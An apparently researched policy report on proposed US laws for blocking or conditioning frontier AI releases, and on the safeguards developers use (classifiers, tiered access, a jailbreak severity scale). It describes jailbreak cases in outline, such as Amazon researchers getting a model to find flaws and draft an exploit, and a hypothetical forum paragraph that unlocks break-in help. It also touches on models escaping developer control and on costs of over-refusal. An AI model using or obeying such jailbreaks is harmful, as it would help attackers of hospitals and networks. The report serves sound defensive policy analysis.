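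Under Anthropic's later draft bill, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by suing in federal court. The bill would also bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, according to Baker Botts.

The draft bill also narrows the grounds for blocking a model. Under the June framework, a missing report or a rushed evaluation could be enough to hold up a developer's next model. Under the bill, Commerce would have to prove a near-term catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The June framework also covered AI that automates research in ways that make those dangers worse.

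Suppose Ferret's developer gives its evaluator two days instead of the six weeks the evaluator needs. Under the June framework, the agency could seek to delay the developer's next model until a proper evaluation was done. Under the draft bill, Commerce might be able to punish the breach, but to stop a model it would have to prove a catastrophic risk without the evaluation that could have revealed that risk. The bill's narrow grounds are easier for a judge to apply and would be harder for a hostile administration to abuse. But unless the bill also gives Commerce some temporary power to stop a release, a developer could release its model while the case was in court. If the model was open-weight, a later victory for the government would achieve very little.

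Anthropic's position on state law is harder to reconcile with the draft. In June it said Congress shouldn't override state laws without enacting a federal regime at least as strong as Anthropic's framework. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic can argue that the draft meets its condition because the June framework allowed legislators to choose court enforcement, but that argument is weaker because the draft drops the procedural grounds for blocking a model.

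### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, reverses this order. The Commerce Department can stop a model first, and the courts review the decision afterwards.

Under the bill, the department would license outside verifiers. Each of the largest developers would hire one to report at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that was enough. A developer that skipped these steps could be fined up to $1 million a day. The bill sets no fine for simply rejecting a recommendation, but it requires the department to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

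A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without waiting for a full technical assessment. The order can suspend a model completely or restrict only some uses or users. For Ferret, the order could stop the public from using the model to find flaws while still allowing them to use it to write emails. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides there's no time.

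A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer can request a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The department can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it if the Secretary makes a new finding based on the facts at that time.

Courts cannot review a provisional order until a final order follows it, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales before any judge looked at the evidence. The government formally has the burden of proof, but during this period its own department decides whether the evidence is sufficient. A judge could then overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. This standard is deferential, so a judge who disagreed with the Secretary would still have to uphold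 the order if it was lawful and the reasoning was defensible.

The bill does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. They must publish a report on each new model before or when they release it, so the department might not see Ferret's test results until launch day. A good verifier might warn the department earlier.

The bill's treatment of state law is still changing. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's November 19 outline would instead set a federal minimum and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Illinois required a verifier's report every three months instead of six, the original bill would probably void that requirement and the revised version would keep it.

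The technology industry wants a single set of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Of that, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in judging the cost of rules that apply to a handful of frontier developers.

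### Review before release

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would require developers to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial modifications, according to MeriTalk. Each time, they would also have to provide information about the model's training, safety tests and planned release. Unlike the June executive order, the bill covers help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks. Gottheimer argues that private testers can assist developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review.

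The NSA's recommendations would generally bind the developer without a judge's approval, but the developer could release the model anyway if the agency missed its 30- or 60-day deadline. If developers submitted 20 models a year and the NSA had enough staff to review 12, developers could release the other eight without a completed review. If a missed deadline blocked release instead, the backlog would grow by eight models a year and reach 24, or two years' work, after three years.

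Khan criticises a similar rule in OpenAI's blueprint because it restrains developers least when the evaluator is most overloaded. She suggests matching the evaluator's funding to the number of models, or allowing a limited extension instead of automatic release. The Gottheimer bill allows a 30-day extension, but that would help only with a temporary backlog. Congress could instead require a short standard test in the first week. If the agency then missed its deadline, models that had passed could go on sale, while those that had failed would stay restricted to vetted users until the review was complete.

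If an agency's silence counted as refusal, officials could also keep a disliked company's model off the market by doing nothing, and the company would have no decision to challenge. Treating silence as permission guards better against this political abuse but less well against dangerous models, because a developer can submit a model when it knows the testers are busy.

As Stan described the Senate talks in September, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a draft that would also let the government block the release of certain unsafe models. The company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to make developers work with government experts.

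### Licences for drugs, aircraft and reactors

A licence puts the whole burden on the developer, who must apply, prove its case and wait for an answer. Before the June order, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying a requirement that advanced AI be "proven safe" before release, and compared it to drug approval. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, then stressed that the administration wasn't in the business of "picking winners and losers", Castro reports in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, an article for the Center for Data Innovation.

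Supporters of licensing usually point to one of three American agencies. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis that endorses approval rules as policy, discusses all three.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to test a drug in stages before they can sell it, and monitors its safety afterwards. But a trial tests a particular drug for a particular condition, and the molecule stays the same after approval, whereas Ferret has thousands of uses and its developer may update it next month. People who want to attack hospitals will also try to make Ferret dangerous, while patients in a drug trial don't try to make the drug harmful. Castro's objection is that drugs are physical and models are information. That difference matters for free speech, but information can also be dangerous, as a program that shuts down a hospital is.

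The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design and, separately, the manufacturer's ability to build copies of it. Copies of a model are identical, so the second certificate would add little. A design certificate fits better, because a developer that changed its design substantially could need a new one, much as the Gottheimer bill requires a new review. But inspectors would know less about a model than about an aircraft. Engineers can calculate the forces on a wing and load it until it snaps, but no one can calculate which prompt will get past Ferret's safeguards.

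The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires companies to get permission to build a reactor and a licence to operate it. A similar law could require a company to get permission before training Ferret and again before releasing it. Mark and Scher suggest it could also require accident prevention, such as cutting dangerous models off from outside networks and guarding against theft of the weights. These measures would address dangers inside the company that a review just before release would come too late to prevent. But inspectors can learn a lot about a reactor's worst possible accident from its design and fuel before construction begins, while a developer finds out exactly what its model can do only after training it.

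An AI law could therefore borrow useful features from these agencies, such as staged review, fresh approval after major changes and control before operation. None of the agencies has a test that could prove a general-purpose model safe. The table compares a full licence with the other legal forms.

| Legal form | Who acts first | Who has to prove what | If the government is silent |
|---|---|---|---|
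| Disclosure and audit (state laws, EU) | Developer publishes or notifies | Government must prove a breach of duty | Developer can release the model |
| Evaluation without a veto (OpenAI's blueprint) | CAISI tests the model | Nobody has to prove that it's safe or dangerous | Developer can release it after the deadline |
| Court order (Anthropic's draft bill) | Commerce asks a judge | Commerce must prove a near-term catastrophic risk | Developer can release it |
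| Emergency order (FRONTIER Act) | Commerce issues an order | Commerce must show adequate evidence, first at its own hearing | Developer can release it, and existing orders lapse |
| Mandatory review (American AI Security Act) | Developer submits the model to the NSA | Developer must generally follow the NSA's recommendations | Developer can release it after 30 to 60 days |
| Full licence | Developer applies | Developer must prove that it meets the standard | Model stays off the market |

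### How the government approved GPT-5.6

In the summer of 2026, the government in effect approved a model without using any of these legal forms. On June 26, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI, Altman and Axios.

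No law had required OpenAI to wait, and the June executive order provided only for voluntary reviews. But on June 12 the Commerce Department had used export controls to cut off public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the cutoff was an implicit threat to every other developer and that the programme is voluntary "in name only".

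That is an inference about OpenAI's motives, since the company described the request as part of its "ongoing engagement" with the government. But it's a reasonable one, because OpenAI had just seen officials take a competitor's models off the market and would have had reason to take their next request seriously even without an explicit threat.

The delay lasted only 12 days, and some partners could use the model throughout. If officials spent that time testing it for cyber risks, the restriction was probably sensible. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the earlier action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But outsiders can't tell what the government checked or what would have led it to refuse. The government had set no public deadline and issued no formal order that OpenAI could challenge. OpenAI waited while the government gave no answer, which made the arrangement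 closer to a licence than the American AI Security Act would be, even though the administration says it opposes licensing.

### Delay, cost and capture

Castro argues that approval before release would be too slow for an industry that develops new models in months. He points out that the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of new aircraft. A review of that length would amount to a ban, but the American AI Security Act limits reviews to 60 days. A fixed delay also doesn't accumulate from one model to the next. If a developer finishes a new model every four months and each one waits two months for approval, customers still get a new model every four months, but each arrives two months later.

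A 60-day review would take up roughly 30% to 50% of the time by which closed models lead open-weight ones on AISI's cyber tests, so hospitals would have less time to repair their systems before open-weight models catch up. The law should therefore let vetted defenders use a cyber model while the review continues.

Castro would rather give CAISI more money and fix insecure software. Both are worth doing under any legal regime. But fixing software wouldn't reduce the risk from biological weapons. With more money, CAISI would produce better warnings, but someone would still need the legal power to act on them.

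A law can also end up serving the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. High thresholds protect most startups. The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed verifier only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Khan warns, however, that the cost of audits and evaluations could hold back a smaller company just as it reaches the frontier. A public testing budget would reduce that cost by covering the government review of new competitors.

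Khan is more worried about who writes the tests, since under OpenAI's blueprint CAISI would develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on data they supply. If the companies shaped the benchmarks, Congress could pass a strict law and the industry would still, in effect, regulate itself. CAISI needs some help from the companies because they have much of the expertise, but it can publish its methods, have outsiders check them and make the final decision itself. It also needs rules for staff who move between the agency and the companies, including a waiting period before they work on their former employer's models.

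The United States has only about five frontier developers, so the government could do the evaluations itself. Khan thinks this might be quicker and more independent than building a market of private assessors that developers pay. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers and protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they commit wilful misconduct. A verifier would have some reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence for clearing a model that turned out to be unsafe. But it would also know that it might lose one of very few possible customers if it wrote a strict report.

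The OpenAI and Anthropic proposals also serve the companies' own interests. OpenAI's leaves release decisions to developers, and Anthropic's draft requires the government to prove its case before a judge. That self-interest is a good reason for legislators to write their own bill, but it doesn't make either proposal wrong.

### Favouritism and retaliation

A politician could use the power to delay a model for political or personal gain. The Center for American Progress imagines a president letting the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or approving a model from a company his family has invested in while holding back a competitor's. It also cites the administration's long legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department has tried to designate a "supply chain risk". Castro writes that this dispute would have looked much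 different if the government could have held up all of Anthropic's commercial releases.

This is the most serious objection to giving one official a broad power of approval. It is weaker against a carefully written statute, because the GPT-5.6 episode shows that officials can influence releases without a statute. The Center for American Progress itself wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

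Several of the proposals contain useful protections. Anthropic's framework would hold equally capable models to the same standards and forbid the agency to favour a developer for unrelated reasons. The FRONTIER Act would require written reasons for final orders, notice to Congress within three days, and publication of final orders with sensitive parts removed. It would also make its emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government used another law for that purpose, the developer could sue. It's less clear whether this would cover a request like the one to OpenAI, since a company that agrees to wait has little to challenge in court.

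The FRONTIER Act still leaves room for abuse. A Secretary who wanted to help one company could issue a provisional order against its rival the day before a launch. The rival might win at the hearing, but by then it could have lost several weeks. The bill limits the damage by stopping the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts. Congress could let a judge review provisional orders within, say, seven days. The government could still act immediately in an emergency, but it would have to show its evidence to someone outside the administration much sooner.

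Anthropic's draft bill gives the best protection against retaliation, because no order takes effect until a judge agrees. Waiting for a judge also makes it the slowest option in cases where speed may matter most. For a closed model, a fast provisional order followed by quick court review seems the better compromise, since the developer can restore access if it wins. For an open-weight model, an order would do little good unless the government issued it before release.

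### Free speech and prior restraint

The First Amendment to the US Constitution may limit all of these schemes. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Castro sees AI models as information products, closer to software and publishing than to medicine, and notes that the United States has long rejected requiring government approval before publication.

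Courts haven't settled whether releasing a model counts as speech. In the 1990s the academic Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get an arms export licence to publish an encryption program. The courts sided with him, largely because researchers use source code to explain ideas to each other. Those rulings don't bind other courts, and Mark and Scher think the rulings would only partly help developers. They expect courts to protect the training algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not the weights, which are machine instructions that no person can read. They also expect courts to protect much of what people write with a model as the user's own speech. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on either question.

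Even if releasing a model counts as speech, the government could still require a licence. Mark and Scher identify four safeguards that courts have demanded of licensing schemes: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal.

The informal approval of GPT-5.6 met none of the four requirements. Anthropic's draft bill comes close to meeting them all, and the FRONTIER Act partly meets them, although its delay before court review could cause problems. The American AI Security Act has firm deadlines, but its standards would depend on regulations that the Commerce Department has yet to write. A licence on the FDA model fails the last requirement, because the applicant has to prove that the product is safe. If courts treat models as speech, Congress may therefore be unable to put the full burden of proof on developers. Congress could still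 let a bad test result create a presumption of danger, since the government would have to produce that result first, but a court might require the government to bear the final burden.

A rule doesn't need the four safeguards if it regulates only when, where or how people communicate, regardless of what they say. A rule based on whether Ferret can take over a network is easier to defend as this kind of rule, because it concerns what the software does. Courts have often upheld restrictions on code because of its function, and one upheld an indictment over the export of nuclear simulation software.

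A rule that a model mustn't explain how to make a pathogen is closer to a restriction on content. The government would have to show that the rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest, which is difficult but possible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop an organisation from teaching two designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully, without requiring proof that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think that rules against AI help with biological weapons could rely on this precedent. A short list of forbidden assistance would stand a much better chance in court than a general ban on dangerous biology, which would also restrict teaching and medical research.

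The strength of the evidence also matters. In September 2025, Mark and Scher worried that courts might find some AI risks too speculative. On cyberattacks, the government could now point to AISI's results and the real break-ins of 2026. On biology, it would have to explain why the largest laboratory trial found no clear effect, and argue that the trial tested older models.

They also see limits on what a president can do alone. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. The administration would therefore struggle to build a full licensing system from existing laws, and any system meant to survive a lawsuit needs an act of Congress.

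### The bills in December 2026

By early December, Congress had passed none of these proposals. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but Trahan hadn't released the revised text by November 29. The American AI Security Act was before two House committees, and Anthropic's bill was a private draft. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

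The new Congress is likely to be more interested in regulation. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats' majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and at 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states set stricter rules. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a NIST-led process to test and verify models.

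Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. An override takes two thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The administration has preferred voluntary testing and light national rules, though its treatment of GPT-5.6 suggests that it values influence over releases. It might more readily accept a statute that confirmed this power than one that subjected its use to deadlines and court review.

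States may move faster. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. If those states pass stronger rules for frontier developers, the wording of the FRONTIER Act's clause on state law will determine whether those rules stay in force.

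## Release with safeguards and restricted access

Whoever is given the power to decide on the release of a model like Ferret will often want to allow it with conditions. Developers already release their most capable models this way without a law requiring it, so legislators can look at how well the conditions have worked in 2026 and what drawbacks they have had.

### What a developer can put around a model

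The simplest safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer rewards it for declining prompts such as "Write ransomware for this hospital". The ability to write ransomware remains in the weights, so a cleverly worded prompt may still get the model to use it.

A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests to the main model and its answers, and blocks those that look dangerous. Because the classifier is separate from the main model, the developer can retrain it within days or weeks. It is less reliable when the same words are harmless from one person and dangerous from another.

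Identity checks let a developer give restricted help to people with a legitimate need for it. For example, a penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their own networks, may need an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The developer can let her request one after she has proved who she is and where she works.

Developers monitor conversations to find patterns that no single request reveals. An attacker might ask for a network scanner on Monday and a password guesser on Tuesday, and both have ordinary uses. To connect the two requests, the developer has to keep the conversations and have software or staff review them. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

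Rate limits cap how much one user can do in a given time. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. With a limit of $10 a day, the same attack would take about five days, giving monitors much longer to notice it. But the limit could also slow a hospital that needs just as much computing to scan its own software, and an attacker can spread the work over several accounts unless identity checks prevent this.

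In a staged release, the developer first gives vetted defenders access to the model, or to its most dangerous functions, and widens access later. This lets the defenders fix flaws before attackers can exploit them.

Several layers of safeguards stop more misuse than one, but the gain is smaller than multiplying their failure rates suggests. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Adding a classifier that catches 95% of such requests would cut the share that gets through to about 0.4% (8.5% × 5%) if the two layers failed independently. The real share would probably be higher, because a disguised request that fools the model may also fool a classifier reading the same text. A layer that uses different information, such as the user's verified identity or account history, probably adds more protection than a second filter on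 the text.

### One model, several levels of access

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of approved organisations with fewer safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). When Fable's classifiers block a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system can send it to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and tell the user. This happens in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic figures cited in Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*.

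Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable into four groups. It prohibits help with ransomware, malware or sabotage of power grids and medical devices, because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do. It also blocks "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing and writing exploits, until it has better ways to recognise trustworthy users. Fable answers many "low-risk dual use" requests, such as scanning public systems, but blocks a large fraction as a safety margin. Fable is meant to answer requests in the last group, which includes secure coding, malware analysis and patching.

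Finding flaws falls into two of these groups. Anthropic wants Fable to find flaws that other widely available models can find, but not those that only Fable could find. This applies an added risk standard to each request, which must be hard to do well because nobody knows how obscure a flaw is until someone has found it.

Restricted access had begun two months earlier with a previous model, Mythos Preview. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, used it to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organisations* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners found over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. About 150 more organisations joined in June, including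 power, water and healthcare providers.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a wider scheme with three tiers, which the company opened in October. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis, and individuals can apply for it. Red Team Access is for organisations that do authorised break-ins, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, with up to 25 users per organisation, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant. Extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage remain forbidden in all three tiers.

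Developers can also give customers a model's results without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a product that scans a customer's code with Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. The customer never gives Mythos 5 instructions directly. A similar product would give the hospital that wants Ferret to check its patient records system nearly everything it needs. The developer would still have to verify that the code belongs to the customer, since the list would also be very useful to a gang that had stolen the code.

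OpenAI's Daybreak scheme has two tiers above ordinary access. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions at launch. The public version can review and patch code but refuses advanced cyber requests.

OpenAI's results with an earlier model show that how much defenders benefit depends on which safeguard the company removes. The public GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of requests for advanced cyber work, such as chaining several exploits together. For defenders in the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, it responded to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI offers in the upper tier, Daybreak Red, responded to 95%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue switched off the filters around the model but left its trained refusals in place, as OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense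 window narrows* explains. OpenAI had to train a separate version to remove those refusals. A company could therefore comply with a law requiring "reduced safeguards for verified defenders" by making a change that hardly helps them.

### How well the safeguards hold

Independent testers have published little about how well safeguards withstand a determined attacker. AISI's Zero Energy results don't show this, because the testers had the cyber safeguards disabled (AI Security Institute, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). CAISI did test Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic, the model's developer, reports that CAISI's researchers agree they are "extraordinarily strong". But CAISI has largely stopped publishing its own findings.

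In the best-known outside test, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of this within three days of Fable's release and responded with the order that took the model offline. Anthropic answered that weaker models could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration, and that the technique had reached only into the safety margin. The company had an obvious interest in calling the bypass minor, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models can easily check its claim. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks routine coding requests more often than before.

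Fable's safeguards blocked every offensive task in the launch tests when nobody tried to evade them. More than 1,000 hours of deliberate attacks produced a handful of successful jailbreaks, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. At the end of June, Anthropic said it knew of no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. GAO staff got past four chatbots' safeguards far more quickly, though the attack plans they obtained didn't involve hacking.

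These results suggest that good safeguards stop casual misuse and make expert misuse slow and expensive, but not impossible. Safeguards can also weaken between versions. OpenAI changed the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra after its resistance to jailbreaks had declined, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Access controls can fail too. Outsiders reportedly gained access to the restricted Mythos model, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

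### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a law that tolerated none would ban every capable model. Regulators need a way to tell serious jailbreaks from trivial ones. At the start of July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale runs from CJS-0, "informational", to CJS-4, "critical", and each step is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Scorers rate four things:

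- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The scorers add up the four ratings to get an initial level. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. They can raise the initial level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they can't lower it.

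In a hypothetical case, a researcher gets Ferret to write an exploit for one flaw in one brand of hospital scheduling software. It takes her forty attempts and a lot of prompting skill, and she tells only the developer. The capability gain is real because no other tool can produce this exploit. But the technique scores zero for breadth because it works on only one flaw, and zero for discoverability because a trusted person reported it confidentially. The effort required keeps the third rating low. The overall score would be near the bottom of the scale, perhaps CJS-1, though the scorers could raise it if nearly every hospital used that software.

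A paragraph posted on a public forum could make Ferret help with any kind of break-in, on the first try, when a user pastes it in front of a request. This jailbreak would score high on all four counts and be a CJS-4. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic gives that rating to a very similar example.

The same paragraph would be a CJS-0 if an open-weight model already gave equally good help. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed the flaw before then would have been serious, but it would not matter today because every scanner detects the flaw. Rating jailbreaks against what is already available makes sense for deciding what to fix first. As a legal test, it has the drawback of any moving baseline, because the rating of Ferret's jailbreaks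 would fall whenever a less careful developer released a comparable model.

Discoverability is also a doubtful criterion for a regulator. A foreign intelligence service may already have found the researcher's technique without disclosing it, and her confidential report could leak. The regulator could use the other three ratings to decide whether the developer must fix a jailbreak, and use discoverability only to decide how quickly.

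Anthropic proposed the scale just after a jailbreak kept its model off the market for almost three weeks. If its account of that jailbreak is right, the capability gain was zero and the rating would have been CJS-0, which supports Anthropic's side of the dispute. That is a good reason for someone else to set the baseline and do the scoring, but not to reject the four criteria, since an independent expert would probably ask about the same things. Software security already has a common system for rating flaws, and OpenAI says it is also working with industry partners on a shared rating for jailbreaks.

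Before a law relies on the scale, several independent teams should score the same set of jailbreaks and publish how often they agree. If one team rates a jailbreak CJS-1 and another rates it CJS-3, a developer could choose the more lenient team. The regulator would also need a rule that accounts for the number of jailbreaks, because the scale rates each one separately and a model with forty moderate jailbreaks may be more dangerous than a model with one severe jailbreak.

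### Who bears the cost

Malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier blocks many more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose people send Ferret a million security-related requests a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious requests and blocks 1% of the others would miss 50 malicious requests and block 9,990 harmless ones. With a wider safety margin, it might catch 99% and block 5% of the others, missing only 10 malicious requests but blocking 49,950 harmless ones. For each extra malicious request it catches, it would block about 1,000 more harmless ones (39,960 ÷ 40).

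Blocking some harmless requests may be justified if the malicious ones could shut down a hospital. It also matters what harmless users get instead, and Fable's switch to a weaker model disrupts their work much less than a flat refusal would. But an average such as "under 5% of sessions" doesn't show that a security researcher may trigger the classifiers all day while a novelist hardly ever will. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's head of product management for research accepted at launch that some legitimate security work would be routed away from Fable.

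The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers complain the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The 2% response rate suggests they are at least partly right about advanced work. Biologists have the same problem, as shown when a model refused bede.im's question about diagnosing infections.

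Researchers who want fewer refusals have to give up some privacy. An individual applying to Anthropic needs a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. For individual access to Daybreak, OpenAI requires identity verification and a physical security key, and warns that users who lose all their sign-in methods and recovery keys may be unable to recover their accounts. These checks reduce the danger from stolen accounts, but they are a serious obstacle for a researcher who has good reason to use a pseudonym, such as fear of her own government.

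Anthropic also requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. A defender's conversations with Mythos may amount to a list of unfixed flaws, which an attacker would like to steal. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. Storing the data this way is better than keeping it all together on the developer's servers, provided the developer can still search it for misuse.

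Early access also has commercial value. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. A security company that has the model can offer its customers a service that competitors without it can't match, and Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. Choosing large companies can still benefit the public. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a small hospital without access to Mythos also receives the patch. The public therefore benefits more when early access goes to maintainers of widely used software than when it goes to firms that sell protection. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* gives priority to maintainers of critical open-source software, infrastructure providers and safety testers, which fits this reasoning fairly well.

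The developer still makes these choices alone, except in the top tier. Anthropic may withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. One of Anthropic's listed reasons for refusal is the risk that someone could force an organisation to share its access. A hospital in a country with a coercive government might therefore be refused, even though it faces the same criminals as a hospital in Ohio. The US government's role in the top tier also gives it influence over who can use the best tools to test foreign power grids. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run such projects. That body could also decide who gets access, which would remove some of the commercial conflict of interest.

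### Different conditions for biology

Defenders can repair software much faster than they can develop a vaccine, so giving them a head start before a model's release suits cybersecurity better than biology. CyberScoop reported that customers of Anthropic's code scanner, which then used the weaker Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A regulator should base the length of the head start on how quickly defenders can repair software, and set a final date so that slow companies can't delay the release forever.

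In biology, there is no obvious date after which general release becomes safe. The limits on a narrow set of dangerous requests therefore have to stay in place, and scientists who need help with those requests should have a permanent way to get it.

Restricted access might be easier to run for biology than for cybersecurity. Many security researchers are freelancers, and a developer has to judge them from certificates and public records. American laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must already register with the government, and their staff must pass a federal security check. A developer could use those approvals to vet people who make the most sensitive requests. Computational biologists who never handle a pathogen would need another way to qualify, perhaps through a university willing to vouch for them. OpenAI has made a start. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026)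 lists "trust-based access" among the safeguards for its life-science model.

Monitoring may also be more useful in biology than in cybersecurity. An AI agent can take over a network in five hours, so an alert that someone reads days later comes too late. Making a pathogen takes weeks of laboratory work, and most novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed even with eight weeks. Investigators therefore have time to notice a series of suspicious questions and visit the person who asked them, if the developer knows that person's identity and has kept the records. This makes identity verification and long data retention more useful in biology, where far fewer people would have to accept them. But closing an account doesn't erase instructions that someone has already copied, so the real-time filters on this small set of requests also have to be stricter.

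### Conditions that a regulator can enforce

The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework governs how capable a model is but not who may use it. A law would have to cover both in terms an inspector can check. The figures in this table are only illustrations for a cyber model like Ferret.

| Condition | Too vague to enforce | Something an inspector can check |
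|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers | "Robust safeguards" | Five outside experts with 100 hours each fail to restore the restricted ability |
| Limit on wrongful refusals | "Minimal friction" | The model answers at least 95% of a secret set of legitimate requests |
| Identity checks | "Trusted users only" | Published criteria, a decision within 14 days, written reasons and an outside appeal |
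| Monitoring | "Appropriate oversight" | The developer stops a planted test attack within 30 minutes and deletes ordinary records after 90 days |
| Rate limits | "Reasonable use" | The cap applies to each verified person, however many accounts he has |
| Staged release | "Gradual rollout" | Access widens on a fixed date unless the regulator gives reasons for delay |
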